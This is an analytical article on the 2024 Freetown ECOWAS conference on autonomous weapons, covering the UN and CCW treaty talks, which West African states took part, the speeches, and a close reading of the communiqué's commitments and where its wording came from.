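# The 2024 Freetown ECOWAS conference on autonomous weapons and its communiqué

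## Autonomous weapons, the UN talks and ECOWAS before April 2024

On 17 and 18 April 2024, Sierra Leone hosted West African states in its capital, Freetown, for a conference on autonomous weapons. In his *Keynote Address* (2024), President Julius Maada Bio welcomed the delegates to the "first African regional gathering" on the subject. The meeting closed with the *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), or Freetown Communiqué. In this public statement, representatives of member states of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) backed the urgent negotiation of a treaty. The conference's chief organiser later presented the text as the region's collective support for such a treaty. Whether it represented that support depends on which governments backed it and what they did at the UN afterwards.

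### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them, without a person choosing the particular target. UN documents often call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. This working definition is close to the one in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, but states have never agreed on an official one. In September 2023, the UN's disarmament office described them only broadly, as weapons that "incorporate autonomy to select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (UNODA 2023).

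An armed drone is an autonomous weapons system when its operator sends it to circle over ten square kilometres and strike any vehicle whose shape and heat match a stored profile. The operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but does not know which vehicle the drone will hit, or when. If a pilot instead watches the video feed, decides that a particular truck is a military one and steers the drone into it, the weapon is not autonomous, even if it relies heavily on software to stay in the air.

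The two drones can be nearly the same hardware. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* describes loitering munitions as drones with built-in warheads that wait over an area until either an operator on the ground or onboard sensors locate a target. The first date from the 1980s. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence either. UNODA counts even antipersonnel mines among weapons with autonomous functions, because a mine, once armed, goes off by its own trigger. A definition wide enough to include mines and missile-defence batteries would cover weapons that many armies already own, which probably helps explain why agreement has been hard to reach.

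Much of the argument is about how much a human being has to decide. Many states want the law to require a degree of human judgement over the use of force, usually called meaningful human control, but that term has no agreed definition either. A rule would have to specify whether an operator has such control when approving each strike within two seconds on the software's recommendation, or whether releasing a circling drone over empty desert for ten minutes qualifies but releasing it over a city for a day does not. A rival wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", appears in the Geneva papers collected in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

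Some speakers include this idea in their definition of autonomous weapons. Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and the chief organiser of the Freetown conference, said in an interview, *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (Ighobor, 2024), that autonomous weapons select and engage targets "without any meaningful human intervention". A drone that strikes unaided inside tight limits set by its operator is an autonomous weapon under UNODA's characterisation, but arguably not under Gberie's. Two governments that favour "a ban on autonomous weapons" may therefore have different weapons in mind.

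A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. A political declaration or a set of guidelines expresses an intention, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. The standard objection to a treaty is that the countries building these weapons will not join. Gberie answered that international law makes it possible to determine accountability "whether states are parties or not". Treaties do not generally bind states that have declined to join, so his claim is too strong if it is about treaties. It is more defensible as a claim about stigma, or about rules that become customary law over time.

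Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. A drone that targets people by their body heat might be banned, while one that attacks only tanks, within a small area and for an hour, with an operator able to call it off, would remain lawful but regulated. Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, an account by a campaign group that took part in the Freetown conference, describes a growing consensus that this should be the basic structure of a treaty. The structure lets states agree on an outline while they still disagree about which weapons to ban.

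### Ten years of talks in Geneva

Until late 2023 governments had discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, each on a different subject, and Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that another could be added. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore become a sixth protocol.

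UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* traces how the UN talks developed. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council, and the CCW's parties decided to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held three such meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties despite its name. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted all eleven that year. In 2021 the group met for twenty days but adopted no substantive report.

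At a review conference in December 2021, the parties continued the talks and affirmed that no one may use a lethal autonomous weapon that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Two years later the group "converged" on almost the same statement. Both statements do little more than prohibit the use of weapons that are already unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) concluded that the meetings had failed to produce even voluntary commitments. This slightly undervalues the eleven principles, though they largely restate duties that states already had.

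Critics attribute this record to the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any party block a proposal by objecting. Human Rights Watch (2022) named India and Russia as the states that had most notably blocked moves towards negotiations over the previous year. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, blamed the outcome of December 2021 on a minority that included the United States and Russia. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, and a blocking state would give a different account, but nobody disputes that one party can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports a case from November 2026 in which Russia refused a single word, "negotiate".

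Consensus also has advantages. The Carnegie Council notes that the rule was clearly important to states when they took the subject to the CCW. This is understandable, because a government with an autonomous weapons programme risks nothing by taking part. The rule keeps the main military powers in the talks, and any text adopted would have their assent. But it also allows the talks to go on indefinitely without producing a text.

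When delegates met in Freetown, the expert group was working under instructions the parties had given it in 2023. It was to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", preferably before the end of 2025, as Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records. The quoted phrase was a compromise that allowed the group to draft without settling whether the result would be binding. The communiqué recalls that in a 2021 statement to the expert group, the African Group had already called for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

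### The Secretary-General's deadline and resolution 78/241

Pressure for a treaty grew outside the CCW during 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had been calling for a ban since 2018. In July 2023 his policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, added a deadline, recommending that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and cannot be used lawfully under humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other types of autonomous weapons.

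The scope of the ban depends on how the "and" in that sentence is read. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, the treaty would outlaw only weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway. If the sentence describes two separate classes, the ban would cover any weapon that works without human control. The same passage of the brief supports the wider reading, since Guterres there calls machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable".

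On 5 October 2023 Guterres made a second appeal, with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war. *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* kept the two-part design and the 2026 date but changed what would be banned. Guterres and Spoljaric wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. They also described the autonomous targeting of human beings as a moral line that must not be crossed. For all other autonomous weapons they proposed limits on where, when and for how long a force may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force, along with effective human supervision and the ability to step in and switch the weapon off. These restrictions are about the most concrete account of human control in that year's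 public appeals.

Supporters of a treaty acknowledged that existing law already restricts all weapons, but argued that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. They said a treaty would clarify and strengthen the existing law.

An appeal by the Secretary-General does not oblige any government to negotiate, but a vote in the UN General Assembly can at least start a process. The Assembly decides by majority rather than consensus, and every UN member has a seat. On 22 December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Sierra Leone was among the co-sponsors. According to the UN General Assembly record, the vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

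What those states voted for was limited. The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

- In the first, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva.
- In the second, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and to submit a report reflecting the full range of them to its next annual session.
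- The third extended the invitation to international and regional organisations, the Red Cross committee, civil society, scientists and industry.
- In the last, it put the subject on the provisional agenda of that session.

The Assembly's resolution did not call for negotiations, a treaty or a deadline. The preamble recognises Guterres's "efforts" under the New Agenda for Peace and acknowledges earlier regional conferences, including those in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago, without endorsing what any of them had asked for. Gberie's remark in the interview that the resolution "supports the Secretary-General's call" therefore overstates it. A state could vote for the resolution and oppose a treaty without contradiction. The resolution did give treaty supporters a second forum and a reason to put their views in writing. The report it requested, the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous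 weapons systems* (2024), is dated 1 July 2024, so the Freetown conference took place after the request but before the report. At the time of the conference, Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument.

### ECOWAS and its members in April 2024

ECOWAS is a regional organisation founded in 1975, with its own law, a Commission, a development bank and a court. Its heads of state and government meet as the Authority. In 2008 the court held Niger responsible for failing to protect one of its citizens from slavery. In early 2024 ECOWAS was in the worst crisis of its history. It then had fifteen member states with, by its own figure, 425 million people.

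Soldiers had seized power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, and ECOWAS had suspended all four. On 24 February 2024, less than eight weeks before the Freetown conference, the ECOWAS Authority met in Abuja and lifted the border closures, asset freezes and other sanctions on Niger, the financial and economic sanctions on Guinea and a recruitment bar on Malians, according to the summit's communiqué (ECOWAS 2024). The suspensions do not appear among the measures lifted, and the leaders kept "all other measures" in place. The president of the Commission, Omar Alieu Touray, told reporters that political sanctions remained in force, according to the German broadcaster DW. GhanaWeb's *ECOWAS lifts sanctions on coup quartet of Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Guinea* (2024) still referred to the four as suspended countries. On this evidence, they were still suspended in April.

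Despite their suspension, the four countries could still have been invited to Freetown. At the same summit, the leaders instructed Touray to invite all four to technical and consultative meetings and to "all security-related meetings". A conference on the peace and security aspects of autonomous weapons fits that description well.

Three of the four, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, were also leaving ECOWAS. Their military leaders announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving "without delay", as quoted in DW's *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit ECOWAS* (2024). But the ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, as Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger Quit Regional Bloc* (2024) explains, and Mali and Burkina Faso gave formal notice on 29 January and Niger a day later. ECOWAS (2025) announced that the withdrawal took effect on 29 January 2025. ECOWAS then had twelve members and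 had lost 17.4 per cent of its population, or about 74 million people.

"ECOWAS member states" is therefore ambiguous in a text from April 2024. Legally it covered fifteen states, but by the three departing governments' account it covered twelve, and only eleven were members in good standing.

CCW membership does not follow these divisions. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists eleven of the fifteen states as parties. Nigeria signed the convention in January 1982 but has never ratified it. The Gambia, Ghana and Guinea have neither signed nor joined it.

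| Standing in ECOWAS, April 2024 | Party to the CCW | Not party to the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| In good standing | Benin, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo | The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria |
| Suspended | none | Guinea |
| Suspended, with notice of withdrawal given | Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | none |

One of the four ECOWAS members outside the CCW is Nigeria, the region's most populous state and the seat of the ECOWAS Commission. A state outside the CCW has no part in its consensus and can neither support nor block a mandate to negotiate, though its vote in the General Assembly counts like any other. Gberie said one purpose of the conference was to involve ECOWAS members that were not parties to the CCW or had not taken part in the global discussions, and that Freetown "brought these countries into that conversation". The three states that left ECOWAS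 in 2025 are all CCW parties, so their departure raised the share of members with no say in CCW decisions to a third of the remaining twelve.

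## Speeches and press reports: who took part in the conference and what they said

### Preparation in Geneva

Sierra Leone's diplomatic mission in Geneva, where the CCW's expert group meets, initiated the conference under Ambassador Gberie, according to *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Fullah, 2024). Bio said in his keynote that the mission had "spearheaded" the effort with the foreign ministry's full support. He also thanked a civil society partner, the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law (CARL) in Freetown.

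CARL's exact role is unclear. The government described it as a co-organiser, and Fullah mentions logistical support without making clear who provided it to whom. Nobody credits CARL with drafting the communiqué. Fullah also writes that the organisers had secured funding, but does not name the funder. The funder's identity would be useful to know because funders often have a say in a meeting's programme and guest list.

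The government announced the conference on 5 March 2024, less than eleven weeks after the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241. The aims were fairly modest at first. According to Owl Press' *Sierra Leone to Host ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), the government wanted to encourage ECOWAS members to prioritise "substantive human control" and to "build momentum towards a common position". By 8 April the aims were more ambitious. The mission's release, *President Bio Hosts ECOWAS Conference* (2024), said the conference primarily aimed "to establish a common regional position". The mission also expected more than 100 delegates to attend and local hotels to benefit.

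AYV News' *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024) describes a briefing that Gberie gave the Geneva ambassadors of ECOWAS countries on 4 April. Gberie told them that Sierra Leone wanted a new binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. Costa Rica's ambassador, Christian Guillermet Fernandez, then described his country's work on the subject. Costa Rica had already hosted the kind of meeting Sierra Leone was planning, a Latin American and Caribbean conference that ended in a communiqué.

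AYV News also reported that the Freetown conference was expected to produce a "consensus-driven outcome document" reflecting the "collective commitment of ECOWAS member states", so the organisers had a fair idea of the result before the delegates arrived. The article does not name the ambassadors who attended the briefing. The Calabash Newspaper (2024) printed almost the same text under the same title, which suggests that both outlets were running a press release from the mission. Several other reports of the conference also reuse the government's wording, so there are fewer independent accounts than the number of reports suggests.

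### President Bio's argument for a treaty

Bio opened the conference on the morning of 17 April. He is a retired brigadier and, as Gberie told Ighobor, was among the first peacekeepers sent to Liberia during its civil war in the early 1990s. He spoke as the president of a country that had also been through a war, and added that he did not oppose advanced technology in itself.

Bio's first concern was accountability. He argued that the world had developed legal and ethical benchmarks for judging conduct in war over centuries, and that national and international institutions had to adapt quickly enough to stop AI in weapons from disrupting them. He did not explain how AI would disrupt these benchmarks, but the usual argument is that a court trying a commander for bombing a market asks what the commander knew and intended. If software picked out the market from sensor data, the commander may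 not have known that the weapon would strike it, and the programmers may not have known that the market existed. One reply is that whoever launches such a weapon near a market is responsible for doing so. That deals with many cases, but it works less well when the weapon does something that nobody could have foreseen.

Gberie used the atomic bombings of Japan to make the same point to Ighobor. People chose those targets, he said, so "accountability could be easily assigned". The example is odd because no court ever tried anyone for the bombings, which shows that knowing who made a decision may be necessary for accountability but is not enough.

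Bio also feared an arms race. He said that as states competed to deploy more advanced systems, conflicts could escalate and whole regions could become less stable. He did not say which states he meant. Gberie was more explicit in the interview, saying that the larger military powers are investing in these weapons because they want to inflict casualties without suffering any, and that the money comes at the expense of peacebuilding and development. On this view, West Africa's main interest in a treaty is to restrain other countries' armies, so the treaty would have to win over, or at least put pressure on, governments that had no part in an ECOWAS conference.

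In the part of the speech most specific to the region, Bio called the ease with which autonomous weapons can be copied and transferred "alarming", and warned that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against governments and already fragile societies. The danger is plausible, but it is less clear that a treaty would remedy it, since insurgents do not join treaties. And if someone can assemble such a weapon from a commercial drone and downloaded software, controls on arms exports will miss much of the trade. A treaty could still oblige states to guard their stockpiles, refuse risky sales and make private possession a crime. Bio mentioned Sierra Leone's commitment to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms transfers, but did not explain how the new treaty would constrain armed groups.

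He ended by saying that West African states should help to shape global norms instead of being "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries" of them. A government could accept this while doubting everything else in the speech, since other countries will write rules on autonomous weapons whether or not West Africa takes part. The argument supports taking part, but it gives no reason to prefer a treaty to voluntary guidelines.

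Bio did not say which weapons a treaty should ban, and he did not use the phrase "meaningful human control". He invited "open, frank, and constructive discussions" in which every voice would carry equal weight. However, the official theme of the conference included "a Path towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument", so delegates could discuss how to reach a treaty, but the host had already chosen a treaty as the goal.

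Bio said that Sierra Leone had played "a pivotal role in drafting" resolution 78/241, and Fullah goes further, writing that the Assembly adopted it "following Sierra Leone's initiative". Article 36 describes Sierra Leone as one co-sponsor among a wide range of states. Sierra Leone certainly co-sponsored the resolution, but only its government's statements support the claim that it played a larger role.

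### What the other speakers wanted

According to ThisDay SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024), an article written by the foreign ministry's communications office, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, urged delegates to "build a regional policy" that they could present to the world on behalf of their peoples. He also hoped that ECOWAS would begin developing a position for all of Africa. Kabba described the question before the meeting as the region's stance on the "existence or application" of autonomous weapons. Opposing their existence implies a ban, whereas a stance on their application could mean only rules for their use.

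The Gambia's foreign minister, Mamadou Tangara, also spoke at the opening. Conteh (2024), in *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué*, names him but does not report what he said. The Gambia is the only state outside the CCW that any report lists as attending, so it is the one confirmed example of Gberie's claim that the conference brought such states into the discussion.

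Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, told delegates that similar weapons were already in use, attacking from the air without human control. Neither Conteh's nor allAfrica's report of the speech gives an example, so it is unclear whether Musah meant autonomous weapons in the strict sense or ordinary armed drones. Both report that he called on West African leaders to adopt regulations that would discourage the use of these weapons in the region. Governments could do that without waiting for a global treaty. Musah is the only named speaker from ECOWAS's institutions. His attendance shows the Commission's interest, but a commissioner's speech does not commit the member states.

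The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, took part by video, and the UN's site lists *High Representative Nakamitsu's video remarks* (2024) under 17 April. According to Conteh's summary, Nakamitsu told the delegates that autonomous weapons concern every country, not only the highly militarised ones. She repeated the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument by 2026 and asked the ECOWAS states to develop a shared vision. She also urged them to engage with the CCW's expert group in Geneva, although four ECOWAS members were outside the CCW.

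Article 36 had much less confidence in the Geneva talks, and in its account of the conference it recommended starting treaty negotiations through the General Assembly instead. Its managing director, Richard Moyes, spoke on an expert panel about combining prohibitions with regulations. The communiqué has the same two-part design, but this may not have come from Moyes, because the African Group had asked for it in Geneva three years earlier.

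The most concrete proposals came from the African Union. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, the director of its conflict management directorate, spoke on behalf of its commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, Bankole Adeoye. The African Union lists the speech as *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (2024). In the African Union's text, Bah made three recommendations:

- ECOWAS should include lethal autonomous weapons systems in "the ECOWAS Convention".
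- Africa should develop a "comprehensive continental position" on them.
- Sierra Leone should use its seats on the UN Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council to champion regional, continental and global rules.

The convention in question is probably the 2006 ECOWAS convention on small arms and light weapons, which bans its members from transferring such arms without an exemption. Extending it would give West Africa binding law of its own, however long the global talks took. It would also address Bio's worry about armed groups better than his worry about an arms race, since it could restrict what enters the region but could not restrain military powers elsewhere. The extension would take some drafting work because the convention covers arms that one person or a small crew can carry, which might include some loitering munitions but would leave out larger drones.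 The communiqué does not take up the idea.

Bah called for a continental position, which implies that the African Union did not think Africa had a comprehensive one in April 2024, even though the African Group had already made a statement in Geneva.

### Which states attended, and how they agreed the text

Neither Sierra Leone nor ECOWAS appears to have published a list of the states that attended. The communiqué is in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States", but it does not identify them and has no signatures. Published reports name officials from only two West African governments, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. Others probably attended, because ThisDay SL reports that Kabba welcomed "other ECOWAS Foreign Ministers", although Tangara is the only one named in any report. The figure of more than 100 delegates was a forecast, and it covered experts, observers and civil society as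 well as governments.

Article 36 describes those attending as government officials, heads of multilateral and regional institutions, civil society organisations and other experts. Six weeks earlier, the Sierra Leonean government had announced that the conference would involve the same four groups, in the same order and almost the same words. Article 36 was there and its description may well be right, but it seems more likely to have been copied from the announcement than based on a record of who came.

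Some ECOWAS meetings are better documented. In September 2024 ECOWAS and the International Committee of the Red Cross held their annual meeting on humanitarian law in Abuja, and the report, ICRC (2025), names the eleven member states represented and has an annex for the list of participants. Guinea took part, even though ECOWAS had suspended it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger were absent, and so was Liberia, a member in good standing. Since only eleven of the fifteen members attended an established annual meeting at ECOWAS headquarters, it is not safe to assume that all fifteen attended a new one in Freetown. The Abuja list cannot replace the missing Freetown list, because the two meetings had different hosts and subjects.

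Even less is public about how the text was negotiated. Conteh and Kamara (2024), in *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges*, both report that delegates and Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister, Francess Piagie Alghali, adopted the communiqué at the end of the conference. Neither mentions a vote, an amendment or an objection. This is weak evidence that everyone agreed, since journalists covering a closing ceremony seldom hear what happened during drafting.

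Most likely, Sierra Leone's officials worked on both Bio's speech and the communiqué, and the delegates started from a draft by the host, as is normal for a conference of this kind. Bio told delegates that resolution 78/241 "mandates the UN Secretary General to seek the views" of governments and others on a list of risks, and the preamble they adopted the next day contains a nearly identical sentence with almost the same list. It is unclear how much, if anything, the other governments changed. Campaigners may also have contributed, since Conteh reports that Alghali praised civil society and international organisations, along with ECOWAS members, for their joint efforts in adopting the communiqué.

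The accounts also differ over who adopted the communiqué. Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) credits ECOWAS itself, while Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* credits "ECOWAS states". According to Conteh, Alghali presented the text as "ECOWAS's position". The campaigns want a treaty and Sierra Leone wanted a diplomatic success, so all of them had reason to describe the communiqué's backing generously. There seems to be no public account by another West African government or by a state sceptical of a treaty.

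Gberie was more cautious on the day. Just after the adoption, according to Kamara's report, he told journalists that the conference would help to forge a regional position and that the region needed one. He was speaking of a common position as something still to be worked out. By June he was telling Ighobor that the communiqué had "affirmed the region's collective support" for negotiations. The two statements are compatible, because governments can all want a treaty before they agree on what to put in it.

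## The text of the communiqué and what it commits states to

The communiqué is three pages long. Most of it is a preamble, whose clauses open with words such as "recognizing" and "concerned". Four commitments follow on the last page. The preamble gives reasons and background that can help in interpreting the commitments, but it makes no promises itself, even though it contains nearly all of the strongest language.

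### The argument of the preamble

The ECOWAS delegates began by recognising that artificial intelligence could support economic growth if countries developed and shared it fairly, but could otherwise deepen existing inequalities and "foster prejudice, distrust and digital dehumanization". Campaigners against autonomous weapons use "digital dehumanization" to mean treating people as patterns in data, as when a machine fires on the heat signature of a farmer carrying firewood.

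The connection between unequal development and a weapons treaty is not obvious. If the problem is that a few rich countries hold the technology, the remedy would be to share it, and a treaty restricting weapons does not do that. The clause may have been meant to reassure governments that they could back new rules on weapons without giving up civilian AI.

The second premise is the delegates' concern that armed forces might use deadly force without "the meaningful human control that is critical for upholding" their ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations. This could support a treaty on its own. If soldiers cannot meet their legal duties without such control, and no existing rule specifically requires it, there is a case for writing one. A sceptical government would reply that existing law already requires whatever control is needed to tell soldiers from civilians. The only answer in the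 preamble is the delegates' view that existing law needs strengthening.

The delegates then recalled their region's armed conflicts, terrorism and "internal disturbances", and blamed inadequate international regulation of arms traffic for making them worse. They did not mention how well their own governments had enforced the ECOWAS convention on small arms. In humanitarian law, internal disturbances are riots and similar violence below the level of an armed conflict, where human rights law applies but most of the law of war does not. The delegates' concern therefore seems to extend to police and internal security forces.

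The last premise is the warning Bio had given in his speech that autonomous weapons may become "increasingly easy to replicate", enter trade and reach armed groups. The delegates reasoned that, without specific international rules, such proliferation would bring arms races and escalation and undermine the region's efforts to build peace through integration. They concluded that states should establish new legally binding rules, with both prohibitions and regulations.

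### What drones in West Africa show about spread

Armed drones have spread quickly in the region, and most of the recorded growth came after the conference. ACLED, which records political violence, counted fewer than ten armed drone strikes by Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate, in 2024 and around eighty in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Côte d'Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north 10 years on* (2026). Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* cites ACLED data showing that the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in northern Mali, carried out 28 drone attacks over the same two years.

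These groups did not need an arms industry. allAfrica's *West Africa* describes militants across the central Sahel turning small commercial drones into weapons. Serwat, commenting for ACLED on an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, suggested that experienced drone operators from Islamic State's West Africa Province might have helped another affiliate carry it out. ACLED had recorded 16 drone incidents by the West Africa Province since 2024, of which ten were attacks and the rest were scouting or intelligence gathering.

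But none of these accounts shows an armed group using an autonomous weapon. The separatists' videos show fighters flying a first-person-view drone, a remotely piloted weapon that the pilot steers into a target while watching its camera feed through goggles. The ACLED totals do not separate out drones that select their own targets. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) refers to reported uses of systems with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine and Libya. Libya borders Niger but is outside the region.

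The evidence therefore supports the part of the premise about copying and trade much better than the part about autonomy. The delegates wrote "may become", so the claim is a forecast, and not a far-fetched one. An armed group that already owns the drones would mainly need target-recognition software, and would have a reason to want it if an army started jamming the radio link between pilot and drone. But a group that does well with human pilots may not bother. The figures also show how much harm drones can do even when no treaty on autonomous weapons would cover them.

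### The four commitments

The delegates committed themselves:

- to support the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument that would regulate autonomous weapons systems through "specific prohibitions and regulations" and respect both international law and ethical principles;
- to work towards stronger regional cooperation and advance "common positions" that contribute to such an instrument;
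- to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society, academia and others;
- to endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position" and work together to implement it.

Only the first commitment is about what the law on weapons should be, and it includes very little about what that law would contain. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears three times in the preamble but in none of the commitments.

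Delegates who disagree about banning autonomous weapons could endorse the first commitment without changing their minds. For example, an army might launch a loitering munition over a border road with a stored profile of pickup trucks carrying machine guns. The munition circles for up to forty minutes and dives at the first vehicle that matches. Nobody picks the particular truck, so the munition is an autonomous weapons system on the usual definitions. A delegate who wanted to ban it could argue that no human had judged this attack. Another, whose army wanted to buy it, could answer that the operator had chosen the road, the profile and the time limit, and that a treaty need only regulate such weapons.

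Adding "meaningful human control" to the commitment would have narrowed the disagreement without ending it. The Secretary-General's July 2024 report to the UN General Assembly lists elements of human control that states proposed, including limits on the duration, area and scale of an attack and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon. The truck-hunting munition easily meets the first requirement but fails the second if it flies out of radio range.

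Wareham's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting* had made more specific proposals on behalf of Human Rights Watch. It urged states to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would make the munition illegal once the army replaced the truck profile with one of human body heat. Neither the Freetown commitments nor the draft rules in the Geneva talks settle even that case. Article 36 criticises the draft rules for lacking a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

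Gberie's later summary made the commitment sound more definite. He told Ighobor that the region had backed an instrument "to prohibit autonomous weapons without meaningful human control". Unlike the commitment, this specifies which weapons to ban, and it omits the regulation of all the others. Since Gberie defines autonomous weapons as ones that work without meaningful human intervention, he was in effect describing a ban on the whole category. The preamble gives his version some support, because the delegates expressed concern there about the loss of human control, but the states did not agree to such a ban.

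### The deadline, the follow-up and the regional position

The commitments do not define an autonomous weapon. This is probably the least serious gap, because negotiators can agree on a definition while they draft the rules, and several states told the Secretary-General that they did not need an exact definition to begin.

The communiqué describes the Secretary-General's call but omits his target of 2026, which Bio had mentioned in his keynote and Nakamitsu had repeated by video. The delegates also only "noted" the call, which in diplomatic drafting implies neither approval nor disapproval. Bio had gone further the day before, when he said that Sierra Leone "welcomes the growing global call to finalise negotiations", in the passage that Article 36 quotes. Some delegations may have thought 2026 unrealistic, or the drafters may just have shortened the sentence. Either way, a government could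 endorse the communiqué and miss the 2026 target without breaking a commitment.

The delegates did not set a date for a second meeting, ask governments to report on progress, or give the ECOWAS Commission any follow-up task.

This makes the fourth commitment hard to interpret. It refers to a regional position that has yet to emerge, then adds "as articulated in the communiqué adopted at this conference". Those words could describe the position, but then it would already exist in the communiqué and would not need to emerge. They could also describe the process, in which case the governments agreed only to keep working, much as in the second commitment. Reading them as the process makes better sense of the whole sentence and fits the plural "common positions" earlier in the list. However, the pledge to work towards "its implementation" fits a position more naturally than a process. A host that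 wanted a regional position and delegates who had no authority to adopt one could both have accepted this wording, though no public record shows that it came about this way.

The French and Portuguese versions of the communiqué, which Reaching Critical Will lists, might settle whether "articulated" modifies "position" or "process". In both languages "position" is feminine and "process" is masculine, so if the translator used a participle for "articulated", its gender would show which noun it modifies. French was the main diplomatic language of eight of the fifteen members, and the English text has no clause about which version prevails if they differ.

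### Where the wording came from

Much of the Freetown communiqué's list of commitments came from the Belén Communiqué, which Latin American and Caribbean states adopted in Costa Rica in February 2023. It ends with four actions, which The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* summarises. Participants would promote the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, advance common positions, strengthen partnerships with international organisations, civil society and academia, and continue their discussions. The first three correspond to the first three Freetown commitments, in the same order.

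The drafters could study their model, the Belén Communiqué, which their preamble cites. Christian Guillermet Fernandez, who spoke to the ECOWAS ambassadors in Geneva two weeks before the conference, had presented the Belén Communiqué as Costa Rica's vice minister for foreign affairs. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article in Just Security, includes a photograph of him presenting it and lists Nigeria among the observers at the Costa Rican conference.

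A small discrepancy in the English text supports the same conclusion. In the published version, the instrument is to accord with "ethical principles", but Reaching Critical Will, writing the day after the conference, quoted the phrase as "ethical perspectives". This matches the Belén wording quoted in Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023). Most likely, Reaching Critical Will had a draft closer to Belén and someone changed the word before publication, although a slip is possible. The change has hardly any legal effect, though "principles" is slightly firmer because a rule can conflict more clearly with a principle than with a perspective.

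Human control may be missing from the Freetown commitments because the drafters kept the structure of their Belén model, not because any delegation objected to the phrase. The Belén text mentions human control in its background clauses but not in its actions. A statement that Ibero-American leaders based on Belén a month later, the Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), also mentions it in the background clauses. Unlike the Ibero-American leaders, the West African delegates kept the word "urgent" in the call for negotiations.

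The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) had produced a more specific text in September 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) quotes its main provisions.

| | Belén, February 2023 | CARICOM, September 2023 | Freetown, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States behind the text | 33 in most reports | 15 | Not stated |
| Weapons to ban | Not specified | Unpredictable or uncontrollable ones able to use force without meaningful human control; any designed or used against people | Not specified |
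| Forum | The CCW and "other multilateral fora" | The General Assembly and other inclusive forums | Not specified |

The figure of 15 is from Human Rights Watch (2023). Even the Belén total is slightly unclear, because Scoop reports that 33 states issued the call but lists only 29 from the region as taking part in the conference.

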